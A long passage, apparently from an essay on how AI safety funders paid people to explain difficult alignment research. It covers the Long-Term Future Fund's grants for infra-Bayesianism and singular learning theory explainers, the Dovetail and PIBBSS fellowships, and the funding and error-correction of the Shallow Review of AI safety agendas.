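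The design made participants think about the reader before they wrote, but it was a weak experiment. Someone who writes one piece and gets comments from three or four friendly readers will find it hard to tell whether a technique worked or the topic was easy to explain. Wentworth's proposal to have readers apply what they had learned would have been a better test, and a small group could have tried it on one another.

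One applicant found the start of the plan too theoretical and suggested that participants write a short distillation in the first week, get feedback and refine it, because practice with feedback was probably the best way to improve. The applicant described distillation as a Plan B if a career in research engineering didn't work out.

Hallgren hoped to run three to five groups, each with a facilitator and three or four participants. The grant would therefore have cost between $730 and $1,620 for each of the nine to 20 participants. That is well above the Berkeley contest's cost per entry, but the contest didn't teach its entrants, and Hallgren could reuse the curriculum.

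The announcement and its comments don't record how many groups ran, how many people finished or what they wrote. One chemistry student new to AI, who had asked on the EA Forum for examples of great distillations, reported that the practicum answered all their questions. The organizers had said they might expand the program, depending on how the trial went. In October 2022, when the first groups were due to be meeting, the fund awarded Hallgren $10,000 for a different project, setting up AI safety groups at Swedish universities.

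### The higher bar after 2022

The fund's managers rated applications numerically and tried to fund those above a threshold they called the bar. They raised the bar at the end of 2022, when less money was available for this kind of work. If their ratings had been consistent over time, the new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier that year.

Applications to the fund also rose, from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had less than $1 million in reserve, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40 percent of the grants that met its funding bar. It was also trying to rely less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45 percent of its funding in 2022. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million.

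Distillation does not seem to have been among the first things the fund cut when it raised its bar for grants. It approved Hallgren's and Udell's grants before the change, and Lintz's, Carroll's and Miles's afterward. Hallgren and Udell received 1.5 percent of the roughly $7.6 million in grants the fund listed for 2022. The other three received more than 5 percent of the about $2.5 million it listed for the first four months of 2023. With so few grants, the increase could easily be chance. Hallgren or Udell might also have been rejected under the new bar. If each had the average 28 percent chance of falling below it, there is a nearly even chance that at least one would have.

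The fund raised its bar for grants several more times in 2023, to a peak in about September. Zhang and colleagues reported that the fund lowered the bar after donors had used up Open Philanthropy's matching offer, and that by spring 2024 it was back to about its early 2023 level. Still, the fund approved 19.3 percent of applications in the eleven months to March 2024, about half the 37.4 percent it approved in the previous sixteen months.

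Two of the grants it singled out for discussion from that year involved explanation. The larger was $121,575 for Miles, made up of a $71,000 stipend and about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. It covered his videos, podcast appearances, online community, work helping researchers communicate their research, and AISafety.info. The managers were most confident about the videos, which typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views each. Many researchers were apparently happy with how he presented their ideas, and he had asked for much less than he could have earned elsewhere. But he had not released a video for about a year. Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the payout report, doubted that Miles's other projects were as valuable as the videos, though the manager who investigated the grant rated them well above the weakest projects the fund supported.

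The other grant came close to Wentworth's idea of an adjunct distiller. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to work with outside writers on turning finished research on activation addition from LessWrong posts into academic papers. Activation addition is a way of steering a language model by changing the numbers inside it as it runs. The managers hoped that academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous and that the papers would draw in more machine-learning researchers. They also wanted to test whether outside writers could do this work reliably, so that senior alignment researchers would not have to spend time learning academic conventions.

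The fund worried that the work could do harm, because better control over language models might also make them more profitable and speed up AI development. Clear writing slightly increases that risk, since it helps anyone who might use the method. Zhang thought the fund had probably made the right decision. By the time of the payout report, the team had produced two preprints, but as far as Zhang knew, no journal or conference had published either.

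A third decision, on a $99,330 grant for the group that helped maintain AISafety.info, divided the managers. They put it to a vote after two of the three managers who had examined it closely were unconvinced that it met the fund's bar. Some worried that newcomers who discovered AI safety through the group's websites would come away unimpressed with the field. The grant passed, in line with the fund's habit of backing a project if one manager was very excited about it and the others were fairly neutral. This habit matters a great deal for a minor field such as distillation, because an applicant needs one strong supporter rather than a majority.

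### The end of the fund

It is unclear how much the fund gave distillers after March 2024. In August 2026 EA Funds closed the fund and launched a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the old fund no longer takes applications or donations. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. It paid out about a third of that money in the sixteen months when it made the five distillation grants.

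The managers closed the fund because they had decided to step back and thought donors had trusted them personally. *Closing the LTFF* (2026), written by one of them, gives several reasons for stepping back. Many other funders had started making grants in AI safety, and the managers believed they could do more good in other roles. Some of the grants they had been most excited about, including grants to individuals, were also legally awkward for the fund's parent organization. A grant to an independent distiller is almost always a grant to an individual, though a stipend for writing explanations is presumably simpler than grants for policy work or to for-profit companies, which also caused difficulty.

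The new fund accepts applications from individuals at any time and expects most of its grants to be below $150,000, a range that includes every distillation grant in the table. But *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) lists the fund's priorities as technical AI safety, governance, and supporting areas such as field-building and forecasting, and does not mention distillation. It argues that the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and training grants for individuals, but lacks organizations able to absorb a coming wave of donations. A distiller could still apply under field-building, but would be asking for a kind of support that the fund considers relatively plentiful.

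The new fund started with about $1 million from the old one. The LTFF's managers will direct up to three-quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a joint funding program that Habryka started. The program expects to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Individuals can apply there too, and the LTFF forwarded almost all the applications it had permission to share.

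## Paying to have one difficult theory explained

In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before starting SERI MATS, and in February 2023 it gave Liam Carroll $8,000 to explain singular learning theory. Both theories use mathematics that most people in alignment have never studied. By 2024 an organization was running experiments based on singular learning theory, while infra-Bayesianism still had only a handful of researchers. Carroll's six weeks of clear writing may have made the difference, but this comparison isn't enough to establish that.

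### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed infra-Bayesianism as part of the research agenda that won Kosoy an AI Alignment Prize in 2018. It is a theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when none of its hypotheses about the world is exactly right. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in. Many proofs that such an agent will learn well assume that one of its hypotheses is true. But an agent is part of the world, so it can't hold a complete model of the world without also holding a complete model of itself. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP in 2021, Kosoy compared this to a paradox in which an agent that hears a prediction of its own behavior may do the opposite.

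Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) shows how badly a missing hypothesis can mislead an agent. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias, but the coin actually gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent assigns a probability of about two-thirds to the side that just came up, which then doesn't appear at all in the next run. The agent never learns the pattern, however many flips it sees.

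An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions and judges each action by its worst expected result across the set. In Gelb's main example, a powerful predictor called Omega has two unrelated questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega picks one question and offers a bet that pays $1.10 for a right answer and costs $1 for a wrong one. Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, values the bet at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1, a gain of five cents, and accepts. But Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. In the other cases, Omega can pick a question he will get wrong, so his true expected result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of about 48 cents a round.

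Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, considers a set of distributions over how Omega chooses rather than just one. In some of them, Omega always picks a question she will get wrong if there is one. Every way of betting therefore has a negative worst-case value, while refusing is worth zero, so she refuses. Bob could avoid the loss too, but only by believing that his answer somehow changes the truth.

### The search for an explainer

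Few people got this far with the original posts, a series of long mathematical write-ups that began on LessWrong in August 2020. In March 2022 the alignment researcher Abram Demski joined Kosoy and Appel in looking for someone to help communicate the theory (*Job Offering*, 2022). Demski had talked to several people who had "bounced off" the posts and suspected that nearly everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three and returned to his notes more than once, but still couldn't confidently use the ideas in his own research.

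The job resembled Wentworth's adjunct distiller. The successful applicant would re-explain the theory from the ground up, help with a textbook and exercises, and edit new posts. Applicants had to be good editors who could understand all the mathematics, including topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis. A day later, Morgan Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the advertisement on to a forum for category theorists.

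Readers' replies supported Demski's suspicion. One reader gave up after four of the posts, tried again, and still couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was. Another, who had a background in mathematics, also gave up, and pointed out that people who don't already know what the theory is about can't tell whether finding out is worth the effort. Another commenter suggested offering a bounty instead of a job, but the mathematician would not have taken on such a long and difficult project for only a chance at a prize. Someone else guessed that a few hundred hours of this work might cost $50,000 to $100,000.

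Demski, a sympathetic expert who had studied the posts, was still unsure which part of the theory was new. Trying to help in the comments, Demski described its basic objects as sets of probability distributions, generalized to have a good rule for updating on evidence. Kosoy replied that a correct rule had been in the literature since 1993, and that the main novelty was combining such sets with the theory of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards.

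Funders seem to have had similar trouble, since Habryka could not find anyone to explain Kosoy's work in simple terms. He said that her AXRP interview had come too late for his evaluation of her April 2023 grant, but her interviews came out in March 2021 and, with AXRP's *14* (2022), in April 2022. He may have been recalling his evaluation of a similar grant in late 2020. If so, his difficulty shows how hard the theory was to understand at the start, but is little evidence of whether later explainers helped.

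### What the explainers produced

A reader later asked in Demski's thread whether anyone had got the job and produced something, and the full reply was "Yes". Gelb is the most likely person to have been hired, though neither the advertisement nor her acknowledgments confirm it. She writes in those acknowledgments that MIRI first commissioned her explanation and that she continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. The makers of a video series on the theory were already thanking her in September 2022.

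Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* came out in five parts between May and December 2025. It starts with the bets with Omega, moves on to the mathematics of reinforcement learning and then to sets of distributions, and ends with problems in which another agent predicts the learner's choice. One reader called the first part the best explanation of its subject they had seen. If Gelb did get the job, the last part came out more than three and a half years after the job was advertised.

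Other people had been writing explanations of the theory. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page lists a summary that Adam Shimi published in January 2021, a few months before the LTFF announced its grant to him. Jan Kirchner's *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (May 2022) applies the updating rule to a concrete case. Kirchner found that an agent that cares a lot about outcomes it has seen little sign of can become extremely sensitive to outliers. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) contains problems for people who want to develop their own proofs.

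The video series followed three weeks later. Its makers worked on it during a summer research fellowship, mentored by Appel. They spent about 400 hours between them understanding the theory and another 320 writing, filming and editing. At an illustrative $40 an hour, that comes to $28,800, more than half of it for understanding the theory. The series has 140 karma, the most of any explainer on LessWrong's list.

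They were also explaining a theory that kept changing. One video covered PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for using the theory to align an AI system, and the video's makers warned that parts would probably be out of date by the time anyone watched. Seven months later, Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) used a new name for the proposal, Physicalist Superimitation.

In March 2023 Wentworth offered $500 for an explanation of infrabayesianism in the language of game theory, and he announced a result in May. A forum member called Lorxus, who also had the bounty in mind, posted a 28-page re-explanation in August, *Untangling Infrabayesianism* (2023). Lorxus blamed unclear notation, philosophical tangles and dense mathematics for making the original inaccessible. One reader could follow neither version and asked whether there was any way to understand the theory without learning topology and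 measure theory, and another wanted a one-page version.

A commenter then supplied something close to that. An ordinary Bayesian has to give one probability of rain, whereas an infra-Bayesian can be at least 10 percent confident of rain, at least 75 percent confident of no rain, and have no opinion in between. Lorxus agreed that this free summary was roughly right. The summary explains why someone might want the theory, but nobody could use it to prove a theorem.

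The following month CarolusRenniusVitellius, who had challenged AISafety.info's article on power-seeking, posted *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (2023). It has exercises and is meant to be at roughly the level of a high-school probability class. The author called it "80%-baked" and had not finished the answers to the exercises.

### The ALTER prize

The largest prize was for research. In September 2022 ALTER, an Israeli organization where Kosoy directs AI research, announced a $50,000 prize for the best contribution to her research agenda by October 1, 2023. An entry needed a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or an unexpected new definition with natural properties, so a clear account of existing results could not win. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and judges would score each from 0 to 4. A winner needed at least 12 points out of 16. Kosoy ran the contest mainly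 to find researchers to hire, preferably ones who could work with little guidance.

The prize drew one entry, which the judges found insufficient. It was apparently from Lorxus, who posted a submission the day before the deadline, less than two months after the re-explanation. For Lorxus, explaining the theory may have been a step toward trying to extend it.

The lack of entries may be partly due to the terms, which would have put off many people who understood the theory well. An entrant might have spent months on a hard theorem and earned nothing, a drawback Slepnev had seen in the AI Alignment Prize, where the sums were much smaller. Poor explanation of the theory may also have contributed, as one commenter replied to the announcement that they were far from good enough to take part.

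### Who worked on infra-Bayesianism afterward

In March 2023, eight months after the LTFF paid for the study period, Malyasova posted research on population games, one of the prize's eligible topics. That is an encouraging result for $4,400. But Malyasova already had some experience with this kind of mathematics. In April 2022, before the grant, Malyasova had written about a theorem on how beliefs converge.

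Several others learned from Kosoy or worked closely with her. Kosoy recorded lectures for the scholars she mentored at MATS in early 2024. Her spouse, Marcus Ogren, edited the lectures and later published a variant of part of the theory. *Announcement: Learning Theory Online Course* (2025) advertised six weeks of lessons leading toward infra-Bayesianism. The teacher, Gergely, had a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy for two years. This may be Gergely Szucs, another of the LTFF's grantees. Written explanations could have helped any of these people, but they could also ask Kosoy directly.

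Some readers understood the theory and were not convinced. David Matolcsi's "mostly critical" review of February 2023 has 109 karma, compared with 66 for the very non-technical explanation he wrote two months later. One critic on the forum objected that the theory doesn't solve a problem with Bayesian agents, which need hypotheses that describe the whole world in impossible detail. The critic suspected that an infra-Bayesian agent would need hypotheses almost as detailed to perform well. A distillation that helps researchers reach this judgment sooner saves them time, even though it doesn't make the theory more popular.

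In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated appeal, Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher at CORAL but raised none. The group at the time consisted of Kosoy and Appel and had spent about $400,000 in the previous year.

### Singular learning theory

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory over some 20 years to describe models such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) produce the same behavior. In simpler models, such as a straight line fitted to data, each setting gives a different result and one setting is best. If height represents error, the landscape around that setting is a bowl. A neural network's landscape has flat valleys, because some parameters can change without changing the error.

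*DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (Liam Carroll, 2023) introduces a series that uses very small networks to show this. The networks contain units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. A unit that multiplies its input *x* by *w* and its output by *q* computes *q* × max(0, *wx*). With *w* = 2 and *q* = 3, an input of 1 gives 6. With *w* = 4 and *q* = 1.5, it also gives 6, and the two settings agree on every other input too. Every positive pair whose product is 6 lies along the same valley floor. Carroll classifies all the ways of changing a two-layer network of this type without affecting what it computes.

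The shape of a valley matters because it determines how complex the model effectively is there. Watanabe's measure of this is the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower where more parameters can vary freely. His central formula scores each region of the landscape at approximately

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the average error in the region. A Bayesian learner favors the region with the lowest score. In an ordinary model λ is the same everywhere, so only the error matters. In a neural network, a simple region can beat a more accurate one.

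In an example with invented numbers, region A fits the data perfectly but has λ = 5, while region B has an average error of 0.01 but λ = 2. With 1,000 examples, A scores about 35 and B about 24, so the learner prefers B, the simpler region. With 10,000 examples, A scores 46 and B 118, so the learner prefers A. The preference switches at around 2,300 examples. Carroll calls such changes phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing, and demonstrates them in small networks by gradually altering the function the network has to learn.

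### What the $8,000 bought

Carroll had finished a master's thesis on this subject at the University of Melbourne in October 2021, under the mathematician Daniel Murfet. Carroll therefore already understood the theory, and the LTFF paid only for the writing. For the infra-Bayesianism videos, understanding the theory had taken 400 hours. If Carroll worked 40 hours a week, the pay was about $33 an hour. Murfet edited the posts, and six other people commented on drafts.

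The five posts appeared in June 2023, around the time of a workshop on the theory and alignment, which produced more than 20 hours of lectures. Carroll wrote for people who knew basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, and mentioned the algebraic geometry behind Watanabe's proofs without going into detail. When a reader asked for a direct comparison with the classical theory, he wrote one in the comments.

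Some readers used the explanation to challenge the theory. One pointed out that computers store parameters as a finite number of bits, so it might be enough to count how many parameter settings produce each function, since training should be more likely to land on a function that more settings produce. The reader asked what Watanabe's elaborate mathematics added. Another thought Carroll had treated the classical theory unfairly, since some of it already counts a model's possible behaviors instead of its parameters.

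Outside the series, eight later posts and five comments on the forum link to Carroll's opening post, most recently in January 2026. At least two of the posts accompany Carroll's own research. Timaeus, a research organization that applies the theory to AI safety, lists the series in *Learn about SLT* as essential reading for people who want to study the mathematics. This is good evidence that specialists considered the explanation accurate and useful, but not of how many newcomers finished the series. The second, third and fourth parts have fewer than 40 karma each, far below the infra-Bayesianism videos.

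Carroll kept working on the theory. According to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*, he then did independent research with money from Lightspeed Grants, and later took a post that Timaeus helped to fund. In 2024 he and five co-authors used the local geometry of the landscape to study how language models acquire the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, and found that it develops in distinct stages.

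### Whether the series made the theory spread

That 2024 paper offers little evidence that Carroll's series drew researchers to the theory, because at least five of the six people who wrote it already knew the theory. Carroll and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts had written theses on it, Susan Wei and Murfet had published an introduction in 2022, and Jesse Hoogland had written a general guide that Carroll recommended reading before his own. The sixth, George Wang, may have come later. The series could have brought in people who worked on other projects, and one paper can't settle whether it did, but this early research came from a group that existed before the grant.

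Infra-Bayesianism also had many explanations, at least as many as singular learning theory and in more formats. The videos alone took about three times as many hours as Carroll's six weeks would have at full time. Filan's podcast, AXRP, also covered both theories. After the two interviews with Kosoy, he spoke to Murfet in episode 31 (2024) and to Hoogland that November.

Singular learning theory already had Watanabe's textbooks from 2009 and 2018, and research groups in Tokyo and Melbourne, the latter with a weekly seminar, none of which depended on an explainer. Carroll could send readers to any of these, whereas infra-Bayesianism had no textbook, and Demski's new hire was supposed to help write the first. But 14 years after the 2009 book came out, Carroll thought AI researchers had largely overlooked the work, probably because the mathematics was difficult. Textbooks alone were clearly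 not enough, and the theory may also have needed explaining in more accessible terms.

The theories differ less in difficulty than in how much of the mathematics a user needs. Algebraic geometry is at least as hard as measure theory, but Timaeus's reading list has a separate route for people with a background in machine learning, who can try some demonstration notebooks and then estimate the learning coefficient of their own models. Carroll's series is not on that route. In *38.2* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland described using a refined version of the coefficient to find a new circuit, a group of components that work together, inside a language model. A researcher can attempt such an experiment without being able to prove Watanabe's theorems. The topics on ALTER's prize list mostly required new mathematics, so a newcomer to infra-Bayesianism had to master the difficult part before doing anything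 useful with it.

Carroll was also explaining theorems that had been settled for years, while Kosoy and Appel were still revising their theory. When a reader asked for a simpler version, Lorxus doubted that it made sense to write one now that the foundations had changed so much.

Ease of experiment seems the strongest of these explanations, but there are only two theories to compare, and they differ in all of these respects. The workshop, the series and a new research program based on the theory also appeared within a few months of one another in 2023, so their effects are hard to separate. Timaeus could learn more by asking researchers who joined after 2023 what they read first.

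If readers' time is valued at $40 an hour, Carroll's grant would have paid for itself once the series saved its readers 200 hours, or five hours each for 40 people, even if it did not make the theory spread. That is a modest requirement for a theory that already had a seminar, a workshop and experiments to run.

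## Research fellowships and field reviews that pay for explanation

Carroll already understood singular learning theory when the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid for his posts. New research fellows usually have to learn their subject first, and an organizer can ask them to write explanations as they learn. Alex Altair did this in the Dovetail fellowship, which began in late 2024 with $60,000 from the LTFF. Four of the eight full posts the fellows published were explainers.

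### The Dovetail fellowship

Dovetail works on agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimization precisely enough to prove things about them. The Long-Term Future Fund had earlier given Altair $8,000 for research on optimization. When Altair advertised the fellowship in September 2024, 14 people applied and three got places. A fourth fellow had worked with Altair in AI Safety Camp, where newcomers spend a few months on a research project.

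The fellows earned $25 an hour and could choose how many hours to work. By mid-February they had earned about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours, an average of about six full-time weeks each. That was less than Altair had planned for, so there was enough money left to extend the three-month program by several months. The fellows' rate was below the roughly $33 an hour Carroll received, but well above the AISafety.info stipend, which came to about $14 an hour for full-time work.

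Altair also spent $2,600 on a website, $800 on a logo and illustrations for the posts, $200 on running talks and editing the videos, and $240 on copy-editing. At an assumed $40 an hour, $240 would pay for six hours of copy-editing across all the posts, far less time than Distill's editors often spent on a single article.

These figures leave out Altair's own time. The LTFF had allowed Altair to keep the whole grant as salary, but Altair expected the program's spending to reach about $60,000 by the end of the extension.

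### Whether good researchers explain well

In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair gave two reasons for encouraging explainers. First, most research is badly explained, partly because academic incentives practically require authors to write papers that are harder to understand. Second, the fellows had to read unfamiliar papers anyway, and writing explanations would show them exactly what they didn't understand and give them good practice at describing their own results later.

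Altair also believed that being good at research has little to do with being good at communicating it, and felt both the camp project and the fellowship had confirmed this. The EA Forum commenter who thought good distillers need much the same skills as good researchers would presumably disagree, and Olah and Carter might too.

The fellowship is weak evidence about whether writing skill and research skill are related. It had only four fellows, and Altair had turned away applicants whose mathematics was too weak, as well as some who were too advanced for it to help. The fellows therefore probably varied less in research ability than researchers in general. In a group like that, writing skill can look unrelated to research skill even if the two are related in the wider field.

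If Altair is right, though, a fellowship that selects people for research can't count on getting good explainers. To take an invented figure, suppose that one in five able researchers also explains things well, and that the two skills are unrelated. A program that picks four fellows for their research alone would then have a 41 percent chance of getting no good explainers. AISafety.info's trial, in which applicants wrote articles for the site, would be a better way to choose fellows.

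Altair acknowledged that a good explainer takes a long time to write and that the fellows could have spent this time on new results, but thought the explainers had been worth it so far. The fellowship had produced two posts with small original results and no academic papers. Altair said that encouraging explainers might have been a mistake, and that aiming harder at papers might have led to more results.

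Altair attributed the lack of papers mainly to the subject. A fellow doing experiments can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write up the result, whatever it is, within three months. Newcomers to agent foundations spend about that long catching up, but they can finish an explainer in the meantime. Altair suspected that someone more skilled could have turned the group's material into papers, but thought most of them would waste readers' time, making them noise in Olah and Carter's terms.

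The four fellows each chose a different project, and Altair could not keep up with the technical details of them all, which made errors harder to catch. Altair had invited some outside researchers to join the group's Discord server and comment, and the fellows met to read papers and textbooks together. In hindsight, Altair wished the fellows had started presenting their projects to one another a few weeks in, and thought some would have been just as happy working on a shared topic.

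### Magdalena Wache's work at PIBBSS

One of the papers the Dovetail group read together was about factored space models. Magdalena Wache's 2024 project at another fellowship, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), was on the same subject. PIBBSS pairs researchers from other fields with mentors in alignment, and its 2024 fellows spent three months in London.

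Factored space models describe cause and effect. Researchers usually draw causes as a graph, with arrows from one variable to another, but these graphs work poorly when some variables completely determine others, as the motion of a gas's molecules determines its temperature. A factored space model instead describes every possible outcome as a combination of independent factors and records which factors each variable depends on.

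Two coin flips can serve as the factors, with a third variable, *M*, recording whether the coins match. If both coins are fair, *M* is statistically independent of the first coin, because the chance of a match is one-half whether that coin lands heads or tails. But if the second coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the chance of a match is 90 percent when the first coin is heads and 10 percent when it is tails. The independence therefore depends on the second coin being fair. The model shows this because *M* and the first coin share a factor. The two coins share no factor, so they are independent however they are weighted.

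In its report on the fellowship, PIBBSS praised Wache's "strong distillation work" for making complex concepts more accessible while keeping the mathematics rigorous, and noted how quickly the work was ready to publish. PIBBSS was judging its own fellow in a post that invited applications for the following year, so its praise is somewhat weaker evidence. The Dovetail group was probably reading the paper from Wache's project, which would be a small independent sign that other researchers found it worth studying.

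The LTFF had already awarded Wache $62,040 in October 2022 for nine months of part-time research, to test whether theoretical work suited her. Her PIBBSS project both developed the theory and explained it, so it is hard to say how much of the fellowship paid for distillation. Another PIBBSS fellow, Shaun Raviv, spent the program studying AI safety to prepare for future journalism.

### Paying for a map of the field

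An explanation of factored space models is little help to someone who doesn't yet know whether to study them or what else people in the field are working on. That problem is closer to what Olah and Carter called noise, and a few funders have paid for surveys that address it.

In January 2023 the LTFF gave Sam Marks $26,000 for three people to spend three weeks reviewing alignment agendas. If they worked 40 hours a week, the grant paid for 360 hours at about $72 an hour, nearly three times Dovetail's rate. The fund's public list gives the grant's purpose but not the reviewers' conclusions.

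The number of agendas a group can review in 360 hours depends on how deep each review goes. In the comments on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a survey from late 2023, someone who had written critiques of three other people's agendas said that each had taken about 100 hours, just to state the disagreement clearly. Marks's group could have written three or four such critiques, or covered 180 agendas at two hours each, the time allotted for each in a later edition of the survey.

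In EA Funds' explanation of its 2021 research grant to Adam Shimi, Adam Gleave described Shimi's literature review on goal-directedness as an excellent introduction to the area. The review was already finished, and it helped Shimi get money for other research.

### Who paid for the shallow reviews

Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the consultancy Arb Research, wrote the 2023 review with a collaborator. They wanted to list every live project in technical AI safety, because researchers often did not know what others were doing or which ideas people had abandoned. They called the review shallow because they were not specialists in most of what they covered. The review has since become a series.

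| Edition | Who paid | Time per entry | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nobody | Not given | About 200 |
| 2024 | Individual donors and Open Philanthropy | About 1 hour | About 300 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving, with some money left from a 2024 donor | About 2 hours | About 800 |

The first edition of the review was unpaid because the team failed to get money for it afterward. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech (2024) asked for donations to the second edition through Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money. He offered three versions. For $8,000, the team would spend 80 hours on a basic update and rely on readers to correct it. For $13,000, they would check more details and write more analysis. For $17,000, they would add a section on academic work and a polished report for policymakers.

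Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at DeepMind, chose to fund the basic version. He expected it to contain more errors than the expensive ones, but thought readers would find most of them and that even a better-funded review would have some. He also thought newcomers would benefit mainly from the list of areas and key links, and less from the authors' opinions about which areas mattered. Leech similarly guessed that perhaps half of the first edition's value had come from putting all the links in one place.

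The project had raised about $10,000 when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend another $5,000. A private donor then offered to cover the rest. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy pointed out that the review would have qualified for one of the funder's open calls for proposals, which covered "resources, media, and communications" that help people work on risks from advanced AI. The call was also a possible source of money for other distillers, but Putz worried that potential applicants didn't know how broad it was.

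### How the reviewers sorted the research

The reviews are organized by research agenda, a loose term for a group of projects with similar methods, aims or leaders. The 2023 edition had four main groups: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) mainly distinguishes black-box work, which studies and controls a model's behavior from outside, from white-box work, which examines its internal workings. Theory, evaluations and several smaller areas have their own sections, and a person or piece of work can appear under more than one agenda.

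The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety began with more than 3,000 links, including every Alignment Forum post from the year and the papers of about 120 safety researchers. According to its *Methodology*, the team used language models to discard irrelevant links and assign the rest to agendas, but found that the models systematically missed things. The team then went through the filtered list by hand. They also tried having AI revise the categories to fit the papers, but the results were poor.

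A typical entry is short. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, covers using weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones. It describes a three-step plan: find methods that supervise strong models better than the usual training on human ratings, check whether those methods stop working as models improve, and measure where the weaker supervisor fails so that researchers can strengthen it. The entry also names three researchers, estimates that between two and 20 people work on the agenda full time, and lists papers.

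The 2025 review describes Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda in one sentence and lists six outputs. That is enough for a reader to decide whether to look further, but not to understand how any of the methods work. Gelb's introduction to one part of the agenda took five posts.

The team also tagged each agenda with the problems it might help solve. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values and only six for the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist being shut down or changed. These counts alone don't show a funder that the second problem is neglected, because the tags are the reviewers' best guesses and agendas vary widely in size. The team estimated that more than 500 people work on one approach, adjusting models by optimizing their outputs.

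The review has mostly dropped one of its original aims, which was to track funding. The 2023 edition listed each agenda's funders and resources where possible, partly to help donors see what already had money. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) acknowledged that this was hard to do, and the 2025 team stopped collecting public funding figures.

### Correcting the entries

Leech and his collaborator expected the first edition to contain more than ten false claims and asked readers to point them out. Many of the people they had described did so. One researcher wrote that the review implied MIRI had funded a piece of work, when the LTFF had paid for it several months after it was done. Another estimated that four to eight people worked full time on causal models of AI systems and listed four of the group's outputs from 2023, which Leech agreed to add. Other commenters reported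 agendas that the review had left out.

Checking a broad survey this way takes little effort, because each researcher needs only a few minutes to correct an entry about their own work. It works less well for agendas whose researchers never see the post, and early readers get the uncorrected version. For the 2025 edition, the team asked ten friends in AI safety to read the draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to skim the parts they knew best.

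Serious errors still got through. AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked approaches to alignment, complained that its entry listed three outputs with correct links but nonexistent titles. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, with a placeholder instead of a web address. AE Studio supplied the real titles, concluded that a language model had invented the false ones and the critique, and wondered how many other entries had the same problem.

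The team had told readers that people wrote the whole review and that language models did only simple tasks under close supervision. Even so, an invented title is a damaging mistake in a review used mainly to help people find things. But it is easier to catch than a misdescribed theory, because anyone who follows the link can see that the title is wrong.

### Readers and the next edition

Leech told donors that the career advice organization 80,000 Hours used the 2023 edition as a standard introductory resource. He also persuaded Nanda that it got enough traffic to be worth updating, but left visitor numbers out of the public appeal. Oliver Habryka thought the first edition did a pretty good job and wanted a similar post every few months. The 2024 edition (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) has 203 karma. One reader of the 2025 edition commented that the series improved their understanding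 of the field every year.

The 2025 edition covers work up to November 30 of that year. Its authors estimated that the field was growing by about 20 percent a year and expected a manual list to eventually become impractical, even with help from language models. They were considering a continuously updated version.

Leech has since paid for a further edition, this time as a donor. In an undated comment on Manifund, he wrote that enough had happened during the year to justify another review, and that neither he nor Arb would take any of the money. He acknowledged that anyone could now use AI to produce a version, but said the AI-made categories had been "extremely lacklustre" when the team tested them the year before. He thought AI categorisation was worth testing again but expected that people would still have to do much of the sorting.

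### Blogging fellowships

Some newer funding for writing about AI has gone to broader projects. Manifund gives budgets to people it calls regrantors, who choose what to fund. Its *Where regrantors give* records $70,000 for an AI blogging fellowship at the magazine Asterisk in June 2025. Nanda gave $60,000 because he thought existing funders had missed a good opportunity. Austin Chen gave the other $10,000 and wanted more people to blog about transformative AI. Fellows could meet that aim by writing about forecasting or the economy, so the fellowship is not directly comparable with a grant to explain alignment research.

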